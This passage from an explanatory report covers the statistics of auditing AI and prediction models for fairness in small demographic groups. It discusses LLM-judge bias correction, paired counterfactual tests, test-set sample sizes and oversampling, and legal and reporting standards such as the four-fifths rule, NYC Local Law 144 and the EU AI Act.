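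estimate = judge's average over all answers + average of (human label − judge's label) over the answers that humans also graded

Suppose the judge approves 82% of 2,000 answers given to members of a small group. Human graders check another 50 answers and approve 38. The judge approves 42 of the same 50, including five that the humans reject, and rejects one that the humans approve. Its approval rate on these 50 is 8 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the group is 74%. A formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a standard error of 4.8 points, compared with 6.0 points for the 50 human labels alone. Adding the judge's grades reduces the standard error about as much as 28 extra human labels would.

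The paper proves that this estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) points out that more judged answers reduce the variance without adding bias. They can't reduce the uncertainty in the correction itself, which depends on the number of human labels. In a fairness audit, the auditor must also calculate a separate correction for each group, because an average correction would leave any favouritism by the judge in the measured gap. The small group therefore needs its own human labels.

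The correction is still needed when the judge agrees closely with human graders. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that significance tests on uncorrected scores produce too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because a very consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a slight systematic preference becomes statistically significant.

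How much the judge helps depends on its correlation with the human labels. With ideal weighting and unlimited judged answers, the variance falls by a share equal to the squared correlation. Arawjo recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 and advises against using a judge below 0.2. At 0.4, 50 human labels combined with the judge give at most the precision of about 83 human labels alone. Arawjo's software does not calculate a correction from fewer than 15 human labels, so it cannot be used for the smallest groups.

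The basic correction can increase the error when the predictor is weak. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, estimated a language model's accuracy on 34 types of task, with about 27 graded questions each. They predicted each grade from whether an older mathematics model had answered the same question correctly. The typical error rose from 8.2 points without the predictor to 10.6 points with it. Giving the predictor less weight, based on how well it matched the actual grades, reduced the error to 8.0 points.

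Kawano and colleagues then combined this weighted correction with partial pooling. Pooling towards the overall average barely helped, probably because the model's true accuracy varied a lot between tasks. Pooling towards a prediction based on the mathematics model's results and the type of benchmark reduced the error to 7.2 points. The error was 5.9 points with a much better predictor, the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly.

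In their second dataset, people had rated chatbot answers on a scale from 1 to 100. The AI judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.40 with individual ratings. The squared correlation, 0.16, is too low by Arawjo's rule, and using the judge for the weighted correction alone reduced the error only from 2.5 to 2.4 points. But the judge's scores predicted average ratings for whole categories of conversation well, with a correlation of 0.93. Combining the scores with facts about the conversations and partial pooling reduced the error to 1.5 points. In one sample, the average interval for the quarter of categories with the least precise estimates shrank from 15 points wide to 7. Those categories also had the lowest ratings, so pooling them towards the overall average alone would have made them look better than they were. The categories were combinations of chatbot and conversation type, so the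 results don't show how well the method works for demographic groups.

The human labels must also come from a random sample, or a sample with known selection probabilities. In real services, people often grade the answers someone complained about. Kawano and colleagues imitated this by making user-rejected answers about twice as likely as others to be graded. Their estimates were too low however many labels they used, and their 95% intervals missed the true average far too often. An AI judge doesn't solve this problem, because its error on the graded answers may differ from its error on the rest.

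### Generated and synthetic test cases

An auditor testing a language model can create as many test cases for a group as needed by changing a name or a sentence in the prompt. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated this for hiring, loan and university admission decisions. The researchers looked for characteristics that influence a model's decisions but rarely appear in its written reasoning. One language model suggested characteristics to test, and the researchers generated two versions of each application, one with the characteristic and one without. They tested seven models from 2025 with 766 to 2,500 applications per characteristic.

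Comparing two versions of the same application that differ only in the characteristic removes most of the noise. Let b be the number of pairs in which the model accepts only the version with the characteristic, and c the number in which it accepts only the version without it. The estimated effect on the acceptance rate is (b − c)/n, where n is the total number of pairs. McNemar's test compares (b − c)/√(b + c) with the standard normal distribution, so it doesn't use pairs in which both versions get the same decision.

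In a test of 2,500 matched pairs, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans for applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than for otherwise matching applicants. The reported p-value, about one in a million, implies that the effect has a standard error of about 0.75 points and that the decision changed in roughly 14% of pairs. The standard error would be 1.4 points with two separate groups of 2,500 real applicants and approval rates near 50%.

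If 14% of decisions change, a single test has 80% power to detect an effect of about 2.1 points with 2,500 pairs, or 3.8 points with 766. A Bonferroni correction for 50 characteristics raises these thresholds to about 3.1 and 5.6 points. The significant effects in the hiring task were between 2.7 and 5.1 points, and the gender and race effects favoured women and Black applicants. Estimates this close to the smallest detectable effect are probably somewhat too large. About a third of the effects detected across the three tasks had 95% intervals that included zero, even though each had passed a stricter test. Intervals calculated without accounting for the pairing would be wide enough to explain this.

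Adding more pairs makes the estimate more precise without making the applications more realistic. One generated applicant had a Hispanic name and a Hindu affiliation, which Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge is an unlikely combination. The estimate also depends on how the prompt conveys a characteristic. Claude Sonnet 4's measured preference for women ranged from 2.8 to 5.1 points depending on whether they conveyed gender through pronouns, first names or explicit labels.

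Even a test with realistic pairs is narrower than an ordinary audit. It shows whether a model treats a man and a woman with the same CV differently. But real men and women may have different careers, and changing the name on a CV can't show whether the model is worse at judging the careers that are more common among women. The pairs also have no real outcomes, so an auditor can't use them to calculate a true positive rate or check calibration.

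For models that use tabular data, such as the hospital's, the auditor can train a generative model on real records and use it to produce synthetic ones. Gao and Gronsbell cite van Breugel and colleagues (2023), who added such synthetic cases to labelled test data. These cases can make an estimate look more precise than it is. Suppose a generator learns from the hospital's 20 returning minority patients, 14 of whom the hospital's model found, and produces 10,000 synthetic ones. If it reproduces the pattern, the model will find about 7,000 of them, and the textbook interval will run from 69% to 71%. The real patients support only a range from 48% to 85%. The generator can improve on that range only by applying what it learned from other groups. This is partial pooling again, but the auditor will find it harder to check the assumption about how similar the groups are, because it is now inside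 the generator.

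## Why representation in the test set matters, and how to design for it

Putting enough members of each group in the test set from the start avoids having to make estimates from only a few labelled cases. Petersen and colleagues call this "at least as important" as representing each group in the training set.

A model can perform worse for a group when the training data includes too few of its members. If the test set has too few of them, a hospital can't tell whether this has happened, so it may keep using a model that works poorly for the group or reject one that would have helped.

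### Juvenile reoffending and depression

Petersen and colleagues audited two models with the same methods but learned much more from one audit than the other. The first model predicted whether young people in Catalonia would reoffend within five years of finishing an educational programme. Of the 4,652 records, about 930 were in the test set. The researchers examined every combination of sex, age, area of origin and province that had at least 100 people in the test set, which gave 41 groups. Most people belonged to several groups, since 41 separate groups of 100 would need 4,100 people.

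They concluded that uncertainty in small groups made reliable statements about fairness nearly impossible. About 34% of the young people reoffended, so a group of 100 would have about 34 positive cases. An AUROC of 0.70 in such a group has a 95% confidence interval of 0.59 to 0.81 by Hanley and McNeil's formula.

The second model estimated the risk of depression from a national registry. Its test set had about 160,000 people, half of them diagnosed with depression that year, and the researchers examined only groups of at least 2,000. AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.75 across groups. In a group of 2,000 with 1,000 positive cases, the interval around an AUROC of 0.70 is 0.68 to 0.72, so sampling noise can't explain a range that wide.

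The two studies also differ in their outcomes, predictors and training data, so this contrast doesn't isolate the effect of test-set size. A cleaner test would keep the depression model fixed and evaluate it on repeated samples of 930 people from its test set. Still, the formula leaves little doubt about the result. It also shows that training the Catalan model on ten times as many people would have left the audit almost as uncertain.

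### What the evidence on training data implies

The best-known evidence for balanced training data is *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020). Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues trained neural networks to recognise 14 diseases in chest X-rays, using images of men, images of women or mixtures of the two, and repeated this on 20 random splits. Networks trained on one sex did worse on the other. Even when a sex supplied 25% of the training images, average AUROC for that sex was significantly lower than with an equal mixture. They could detect this because they tested men and women separately, with the same number of images of each disease.

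Later studies found a less regular pattern. *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023) used the same two X-ray collections. If imbalance alone caused the gaps, the models should do better for each sex whenever it was the majority in training, but for most diseases this didn't happen. For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), the models did better for men in one collection and for women in the other. In *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging* (2022), the sex ratio of the training data had no significant effect on a logistic regression that detected Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, but some effect on a neural network. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026), a standard model did better for men when most training images came from men, but equally well for both sexes when 95% came from women.

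Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, varied a group's share of the data used for fine-tuning, the last stage of training, from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether they made up none or all of this data. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the fine-tuning data included none of them. Both models had already been trained on a mixed sample, so these results don't show what happens when a group is absent from training altogether. The researchers suggest that a group's share matters more when the model represents the group's members differently from everyone else.

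Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, offer a formula that allows for both patterns. A model's average error in group g is roughly

σ²/n_gᵖ + τ²/n^q + δ

Here n_g is the number of training cases from the group, n is the number from all groups, and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. The other symbols are constants that the researchers estimate by training models on datasets of different sizes and compositions. When the second term is large and the first is small, training cases from other groups help almost as much as the group's own.

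The standard error of a group's test result depends on the number of test cases from that group and has no such second term, unless the auditor makes an assumption about how the groups resemble each other.

*A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a kidney-injury model. A standard calculation gives a recommended minimum of 511 intensive-care patients for developing the model, of whom about 370 would be White and 13 Asian. If the model leaves out ethnicity, the expected 95% interval around a patient's predicted risk averages 17 percentage points wide for both groups, because data from all patients are used to estimate the effects of age, blood tests and other predictors. If the model includes ethnicity, the recommended minimum rises to 795, and at that size the average width is 13 points for White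 patients and 35 for Asian patients.

The equal widths in the first version don't show that the model is equally accurate for both groups. If Asian patients have a different risk from other patients with the same age and test results, a model that ignores ethnicity will be wrong for them, and the intervals won't reveal it. Test cases could reveal it, but 13 Asian patients would include only about two with kidney injury.

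Petersen and colleagues' claim is therefore about knowing how well a model works for each group. They didn't measure how much a group gains or loses when some of its cases move from training to testing, and the studies above suggest that this effect varies by group. That variation is a good reason to test each group properly, because otherwise nobody knows which groups need more training data. But once a precise test has shown that a model works badly for a group, more test cases won't improve the model. Training data may well matter more at that point, and Petersen and colleagues recommend collecting more and better data from groups that a model serves poorly.

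### How many test cases a group needs

An auditor can work out the necessary size of a test set before collecting any data. For a true positive rate p and a margin of error m on each side, the number of positive cases needed is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m²

With an expected rate of 80% and a margin of 5 points, the auditor needs 3.84 × 0.16/0.0025, or 246, positive cases from the group. At a base rate of 10%, finding that many takes 2,460 group members. If the group makes up 2% of a test set that mirrors the population, the whole test set needs 123,000 people.

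| Margin of error | Positive cases in the group | People in the group | People in the whole test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 62 | 620 | 31,000 |
| ±5 points | 246 | 2,460 | 123,000 |
| ±3 points | 683 | 6,830 | 341,500 |

The hospital in the running example tested 10,000 patients. If that is a year's intake, the hospital would need more than 12 years of records to reach a margin of 5 points, and it may have replaced the model by then.

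These numbers are also slightly optimistic. The auditor doesn't know the true positive rate in advance, and a rate of 70% would require 323 positive cases instead of 246. The number of positive cases also varies by chance, so a sample of 2,460 people will include fewer than 246 about half the time. Testing about 2,660 people gives a 90% chance of getting at least 246. If some records will be missing outcomes or predictors, the auditor should divide the target by the share of complete records, using the group's own share if its records are less complete than others.

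Medical researchers often use a simpler rule. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommend at least 100 positive cases and ideally 200 or more. *External validation of clinical prediction models* cites similar advice, with a preference for more than 250 positive and 250 negative cases. The rule was meant for a whole test set. If a group that makes up 2% of the test set has the same base rate as everyone else, it will supply about two of every 100 positive cases. Even 100 positive cases from the group would give a margin of error of about 8 percentage points around a rate of 80%.

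Other metrics need their own sample-size calculations. For AUROC, *powerROC* (2025), a web tool, takes an expected AUROC and base rate and increases the sample size until the 95% interval is narrow enough. It recommends a total width of at most 0.1. Reaching that width with an AUROC of 0.75 and a base rate of 10% would take about 130 positive cases, or 1,300 people from the group, by Hanley and McNeil's formula.

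Calibration usually takes more data to measure than AUROC does. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) planned a test of a model that predicts whether patients in hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate. About 43% of these patients do. The test needed 347 patients for an AUROC interval 0.1 wide, but 949, including 408 who deteriorate, for a calibration slope interval 0.3 wide. An auditor who wanted to measure the slope as precisely for a 2% group with similar scores and outcomes would need a proportional test set of about 47,000 patients.

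The width of a slope's interval is hard to interpret, so another suggestion is to simulate many test sets of the planned size from a perfectly calibrated model and plot all the calibration curves together. With 949 patients, the observed risk at most scores varied by about 5 to 15 points between simulations. The auditor can then ask doctors whether this much variation would affect a treatment decision.

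All these targets are for measuring one group's result precisely. Detecting a gap between groups can take many more people. Roy and colleagues estimated that detecting a 5-point gap required about 8,000, and no group in their benchmark was that large.

### Taking more than a proportional share

A proportional sample is inefficient for comparing groups because extra majority patients barely improve the estimate of the gap, as in the hospital example. In the test set of 123,000, with a true positive rate of 80% in both groups, doubling the number of majority patients would reduce the gap's margin of error only from 5.05 to 5.02 percentage points.

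The auditor can save a great deal of work by oversampling, which means testing more members of the small group than its share of the population. Each design below gives a margin of 5 points for the gap:

| Minority share of the test set | Minority patients | Majority patients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (proportional) | 2,510 | 122,990 | 125,500 |
| 18% | 3,000 | 13,630 | 16,630 |
| 50% | 4,920 | 4,920 | 9,840 |

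The equal split needs the fewest people in total, but almost twice as many minority patients as the proportional design. If minority patients are hard to find, the design in the middle row may be more practical. In any of these designs, the extra cases must be different people, because copying existing records (also called oversampling in training software) makes an interval narrower without adding information.

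Oversampling distorts population-wide figures, such as overall accuracy, but weights can correct them. In the equal split, each minority patient gets a weight of 0.04 and each majority patient a weight of 1.96, which restores the 2% and 98% shares. The weighted estimate of overall accuracy loses some precision and is only about as precise as one from a proportional sample of 5,100 people.

Weighting can't replace oversampling, because a weight shared by every member of a group cancels out of that group's error rate and leaves its standard error unchanged. Rolf and colleagues proved a related result about averages over all groups. Sampling a better mix of groups usually gives the same expected result as weighting a poor mix, with lower variance. Their proof takes the model as fixed, so it applies to test data as well as training data.

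The best mix in that proof gives each group cases in proportion to the product of its weight in the average and the standard deviation of its results. Survey statisticians have studied such allocations since at least 1934, when Jerzy Neyman wrote about them. The rule minimises uncertainty about the overall average, so with ordinary population weights it would give a group that makes up 2% of the population about 2% of the cases. An auditor who wants a precise result for every group has to set a separate target for each.

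### Making more of existing records

Many developers can't collect new data and have to divide one dataset between training and testing. Petersen and colleagues kept the share of reoffenders equal across the parts of the Catalan data, but left each group's share to chance. If a group had 50 reoffenders in the full dataset, a random 20% test set would contain 10 of them on average but could easily contain 5 or 15. Splitting each group's reoffenders and non-reoffenders separately fixes the number at 10.

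A developer can also reserve a larger share of a small group's records for testing. Suppose a group has 1,000 records, 100 of them positive, and the developer uses 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. The margin of error around a true positive rate of 80% is 18 points. Moving 300 records from training to testing reduces the margin to 11 points but leaves 400 for training. Under Rolf and colleagues' formula with an exponent p of 0.5, the part of the error that depends on the group's own data would grow by about a third. The importance of that increase depends on how much the model learns from other groups.

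Cross-validation avoids this choice because it uses every record for testing. In the Catalan study, a group with 100 people in the test set would have had about 500, and the margin around an AUROC of 0.70 would have shrunk from 0.11 to about 0.05. *Tutorial*, a guide for researchers who predict blood clots, recommends cross-validation or the bootstrap over a single random split. However, none of the models that cross-validation evaluates is the final one. A hospital that buys a finished model doesn't need cross-validation, because it can test the model on all its own labelled records, provided the developer didn't train on them.

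If one hospital has too few patients, the auditor can combine data from several, as Riley and colleagues suggest in their guide to test-set size. Pooling 20 positive minority cases from each of ten hospitals would give a margin of 5.5 points around a rate of 80%. If the true rate varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 5 points, the margin for the average over such hospitals is 6.4 points. The rate at any one hospital could still be 10 points above or below that average.

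Pooling can also create a false gap between groups. If most minority patients attend the hospital where the model works worst, the pooled data will make the model look worse for them even if it performs equally well for both groups within each hospital. The auditor can avoid this by measuring the gap within each hospital and then averaging the gaps.

### Enough cases and the right cases

A test set can include plenty of cases from every group and still misrepresent the people the model will be used on. *Machine learning for medical imaging* warns that researchers usually test on a random subset of the pool that supplied their training data, although the test data should match the patients the model is meant for. For example, research volunteers with early symptoms may differ considerably from patients referred to hospital by their doctors.

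Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, measured how the composition of a test set affects fairness results. They tested eight methods meant to make a language model's income predictions fairer, each on two kinds of 512-person sample from the Adult data. The balanced samples had equal numbers from each group and equal numbers of high and low earners, while the random samples kept the real proportions. The researchers drew each kind three times. The table gives the average gap between groups.

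| Gap | Balanced samples | Random samples |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, by sex | 7.4 points | 16.2 points |
| Selection rate, by race | 5.7 points | 11.5 points |
| True positive rate, by sex | 9.3 points | 8.9 points |
| True positive rate, by race | 9.0 points | 17.2 points |

The selection-rate gap should change, because it depends on the share of each group that has a high income. Suppose a model has a true positive rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups. If 30% of one group and 10% of the other have a high income, the model will select 36.5% of the first group and 25.5% of the second. In a test set where half of each group has a high income, it will select 47.5% of both, and the gap will disappear.

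The true positive rate, however, is calculated only from high earners, so changing their proportion shouldn't affect it on average. The larger gap by race is more likely to be noise. A random sample of 512 people from the Adult data contains about a dozen high earners who aren't White, compared with 128 in a balanced sample. If the true positive rate is about 75% in both groups, chance alone will produce an average absolute gap of about 11 points in the random samples and 4 points in the balanced ones. The comparison by sex should also have become noisier. Its gap didn't grow, but three samples are too few to expect a regular pattern.

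Li and colleagues conclude that balanced test sets make models look fairer than they are, and recommend realistic proportions. This is right for selection rates, positive predictive value and calibration, which all depend on the base rate. For true and false positive rates, a balanced sample is usually better, as long as the auditor draws people at random within each combination of group and outcome. An auditor who knows the real proportions can use one balanced sample for all of these metrics, by weighting it to restore those proportions for the metrics that depend on them.

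The depression study in the national registry used a similar design, with equal numbers of people with and without a diagnosis. If 5% of a group had depression, a random sample would need 20,000 members to include 1,000 positive cases, while this design needs 2,000. The design leaves AUROC unchanged on average. But Petersen and colleagues also adjusted the model's probabilities on balanced data, so the model's good calibration applies to a population in which half the people have depression. A score of 50% from this model would greatly overstate the risk for most people in the real population.

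Random sampling within each outcome also preserves differences between the groups' cases. In one X-ray collection, *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found chest drains in 49.5% of men with a collapsed lung and 42.8% of women with one. A drain is a treatment for the condition, so a model may learn to recognise the drain instead of the disease. Such a model would find a larger share of the men than of the women with the condition, but would be of little use for untreated patients of either sex. If the hospital wants to find untreated patients, the auditor should test the model separately on men and women without drains, which requires enough cases of each.

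### Wrong labels, missing people and the cost of testing

More test cases don't correct errors in the labels. Suppose a hospital's records wrongly count some planned visits as unplanned returns, which mislabels 1% of the majority patients who didn't really return and 5% of the minority patients who didn't. The model finds 80% of the patients who really return and wrongly flags 15% of the others, in both groups. If 10% of each group really return, the measured true positive rate will be about 75% for the majority and 60% for the minority. This 15-point gap comes entirely from the labels, and a larger test set would measure it more precisely but not remove it.

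Label errors can hide a real gap between groups as well as create a false one. Petersen and colleagues warn that biased labels, biased selection or a poor substitute for the true outcome can conceal any amount of unfairness. In a registry, for example, people with depression who never see a doctor count as healthy. If they are more common in one group, the model may learn to underestimate that group's risk, and its predictions will still match the labels in the test set. Larrazabal and colleagues used labels that software had extracted from radiologists' reports, so errors by the software or the radiologists would affect their comparison of the sexes. Having experts relabel a random sample from each group would show how common such errors are, although it wouldn't find patients who are missing from the records.

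Creating labels takes time, as does checking them. At ten minutes per record, the time Gao and Gronsbell report for a discharge summary, labelling the 125,500 patients in the proportional design would take about 20,900 hours, compared with 1,640 hours for the equal split. At some point, extra precision is no longer worth a larger sample. In Riley and colleagues' covid-19 example, narrowing the interval for the calibration slope from 0.3 to 0.2 would have raised the sample from 949 to 2,137 patients but made the calibration curves only slightly more stable.

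Oversampling also puts more of the burden on the small group. To draw the sample, the auditor has to know who belongs to the group, which may require sensitive information that people would rather not give. In the equal split, a minority patient is about 49 times as likely as a majority patient to have their records examined. Rolf and colleagues note that collecting data from specific groups can subject them to excessive surveillance or bypass their consent.

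Publishing the number of cases behind each figure creates another privacy risk, because a table that reports one positive case in a small intersectional group may identify the person concerned. The auditor can merge categories in the public version and give the full table to an independent reviewer bound by confidentiality.

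## What laws and reporting standards ask about small groups

Laws and reporting standards influence which groups auditors test and what they publish about them. The best-known numerical rule comes from US employment law, and software developers also use it as a general test of fairness.

### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 four US federal agencies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which cover tests, interviews and other ways of choosing employees. The EEOC (2024), which enforces employment discrimination law, includes them in its regulations. Under the Guidelines, a procedure has an "adverse impact" if it selects members of one race, sex or ethnic group at a substantially lower rate than members of another. The employer then has to justify the procedure, for example by showing that test scores predict performance at work.

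The agencies generally decide what counts as substantially lower by using the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. A ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, indicates adverse impact. If an employer hires 60% of white applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants, the ratio is 0.75.

The ratio ignores how many people applied. Suppose a fair tool selects 20% of applicants from every group in the long run, and an auditor compares a group of 30 with a very large one. The small group's ratio falls below four-fifths if the tool selects fewer than 16% of its members, or at most four people. This happens by chance about one time in four. The table gives the probability for other group sizes and selection rates.

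| True selection rate in both groups | Group of 30 | Group of 100 | Group of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 55% | 26% | 18% |
| 20% | 26% | 13% | 3% |
| 60% | 10% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |

Chance can also favour the small group. If the tool selects eight or more of the 30, their selection rate is at least 27%, and the large group's 20% is less than four-fifths of that. This happens 24% of the time, so a fair tool seems to have an adverse impact on one group or the other in about half of audits of this size.

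The rule misses real disparities too. If the tool's true selection rates are 20% for the large group and 14% for the small one, the true ratio is 0.7, but a tool tested on 30 people from the small group still passes 41% of the time. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* reports substantial rates of both kinds of error. Simulations in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* also produced frequent false alarms, and adding a significance test removed many of them.

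### How the Guidelines treat small numbers

Under the Guidelines, a ratio below four-fifths may not count as adverse impact if the differences are "based on small numbers and are not statistically significant". When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may consider results from a longer period, or from similar use of the same procedure elsewhere. In large samples, a ratio above four-fifths may still count as adverse impact if the difference is significant both statistically and in practice.

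The EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines*, a set of official questions and answers, gives two examples. In one, an employer selects three of 20 men and one of 10 women, which it treats as too few people for a finding of adverse impact. In the other, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and three of 20 Black applicants, so the Black selection rate is 0.75 times the white rate. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant and one fewer white applicant, the Black selection rate would have been higher. The document describes enforcement as generally inappropriate when changing one hire would reverse the result.

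This one-person check catches only the most fragile results. It wouldn't prevent any of the false alarms against the group of 30, because a group with four people selected would still be behind the large group if one more person were selected.

A significance test at the 5% level would prevent nearly all of these false alarms. The result would be significant only if the tool selected at most one of the 30, which happens about 1% of the time when the tool is fair. But if the tool's true selection rate for the small group were 10%, half the large group's rate, the test would detect the disadvantage only 18% of the time, compared with 82% for the four-fifths rule. The agencies gave the test's lack of power as their reason for relying mainly on the ratio.

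The Guidelines also limit which groups employers have to assess. Annual assessments cover groups that make up at least 2% of the local labour force or of the relevant workforce, but employers must also keep records for smaller groups. Employers don't have to assess combinations of race and sex. The agencies reasoned that a neutral procedure with no adverse impact on any race or sex is unlikely to have one on a combination of them. This assumption about typical procedures fails in Kearns and colleagues' example of a model that looks fair when race and sex are checked separately but selects no Black women.

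Courts have never had to follow the four-fifths rule. Raghavan and Kim explain in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact, the legal term for a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group. Courts usually look at statistical significance, and some have rejected low ratios from small samples.

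Raghavan and Kim compare two firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women. One has 100 applicants of each sex and the other has 10. They rightly call the disparity more meaningful at the larger firm, but it isn't significant at the 5% level at either firm. A standard test for two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.10 for the larger firm and 0.61 for the smaller one.

### The Guidelines since 2025

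The federal government now opposes the Guidelines for reasons unrelated to sample size. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued that the Guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional. It objected that they allow liability for unequal outcomes regardless of the employer's likely intent, and so pressure employers to make decisions based on race. Former agency leaders dispute the Office's reading of Supreme Court precedent, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*.

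The Guidelines were still in effect when the Office of Legal Counsel published its opinion on June 9, 2026. OPM, the agency that manages federal hiring, has since removed references to them from its regulations (OPM, 2026). In July, the EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November rescinding the Guidelines' interpretive parts from January 2027 (National Law Review, *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda*, 2026). The EEOC later sent the proposed rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

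Rescission wouldn't change Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. Private plaintiffs and state agencies could still bring disparate-impact claims under it, and the law contains no four-fifths threshold or minimum sample size. For small groups, a separate EEOC proposal to end the recordkeeping requirements may matter more. An employer that hires only a few people from a group each year can't assess its hiring over a longer period if it has discarded the earlier records.

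### New York City's bias audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote in the city. An independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) based the required calculations on the federal Guidelines. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), the auditor calculates each category's selection rate and divides it by the highest rate among the categories. If the tool produces scores, the auditor uses the share of people in each category who score above the overall median instead of the selection rate. The audit covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. With two sexes and seven racial and ethnic categories,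 there are 14 combinations.

Comparing every category with the highest one makes noise look like disparity. Suppose each of the 14 combinations has 100 applicants and a fair tool gives every applicant a 20% chance of selection. The highest selection rate will average about 27% and the lowest about 13%, so the lowest category will typically have an impact ratio of about 0.5. Even a category at exactly 20% will have a ratio of about 0.75.

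The auditor may leave a category out of the impact-ratio calculations if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must then include the auditor's reasons, the number of applicants in the category, and the category's selection or scoring rate. This is better than omitting the group entirely, because readers can calculate the missing ratio themselves.

But a percentage is a poor guide to whether a category has enough people. In an audit of 1,000 applicants, the auditor must include a category of 20 people. Even if a fair tool selects 20% of everyone, that category's selection rate will fall below four-fifths of a very large group's rate about 41% of the time. Yet the auditor could exclude a category of 19,000 people from an audit of a million applicants, although its selection rate would have a standard error of only about 0.3 percentage points.

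The rule doesn't require confidence intervals, significance tests or a minimum impact ratio. The summary includes the number of applicants in each category, so a reader can often calculate the interval. If a tool selects four people from a category of 30, the Wilson interval for the selection rate is 5% to 30%. If a very large category has a selection rate of 20%, the smaller category's impact ratio is 0.67, with an interval from about 0.3 to 1.5.

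Small employers can use an audit that combines data from several employers, but those that have already used the tool must contribute their own data. If there isn't enough historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data. The rule doesn't define "statistically significant" or specify how many people each category needs. In DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*, the Future of Privacy Forum had asked the department to clarify what makes an audit adequate, because the law defined the ratio but not how to conduct a sound audit.

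### The EU AI Act

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for the data used to train, validate and test high-risk systems, which include many tools for hiring, credit scoring and medical diagnosis. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. It must also have appropriate statistical properties for the people or groups on whom the system is meant to be used. Providers must look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance.

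These duties are binding, but they don't yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act doesn't set a minimum group size, require confidence intervals or list groups that providers may exclude. It also allows providers to meet the requirements on representativeness and statistical properties through a combination of datasets. A provider could argue that having many minority cases in the training set makes up for having few in the test set, although this wouldn't make the group's test results more precise. Other parts of the Act require providers to document accuracy for specific groups, where appropriate, but don't specify how precise the estimates must be.

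An auditor also has to know who belongs to each group. EU data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data, which includes ethnicity, religion and health but not sex or age. Article 10(5) of the 2024 text of the EU AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. They must also limit access to the sensitive data, not pass it to other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

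These safeguards protect the people in the data, but they make small groups harder to test. A ban on sharing sensitive data makes it harder for hospitals to pool records of minority patients, and early deletion can prevent an auditor from accumulating cases over several years. The European Commission's 2025 Digital Omnibus proposal would have moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to systems that aren't high-risk, so providers should check the amended text before relying on the 2024 version.

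### Medical research and medical devices

TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 reporting guideline for studies of medical prediction models, is more explicit about uncertainty. Under its 27-item checklist, researchers should report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups. They should also state how many participants and outcome events each analysis included, justify the sample size separately for developing and evaluating the model, and compare the evaluation data with the development data.

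The checklist isn't law, although a journal can require it for publication. It doesn't set a minimum group size, and researchers decide which subgroups are key. They could justify the size of the whole test set with a standard calculation even if one group had only two positive cases. If they reported that group's result, however, the wide interval would show that it was very uncertain.

The STANDING Together recommendations, also from 2024, concentrate on the data. Creators of health datasets should describe who is in them and who may be missing. Those who use the datasets to build or test AI should identify in advance the groups at risk of harm and evaluate the system for them. Naming the groups beforehand makes it harder to drop one quietly after a poor result. The recommendations are voluntary too, and they set no minimum group size.

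In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. It recommends using test data that represent the patients a device is meant for and providing results for relevant subgroups. Unlike FDA rules, FDA guidance isn't binding, so manufacturers can use another approach if it satisfies the law.

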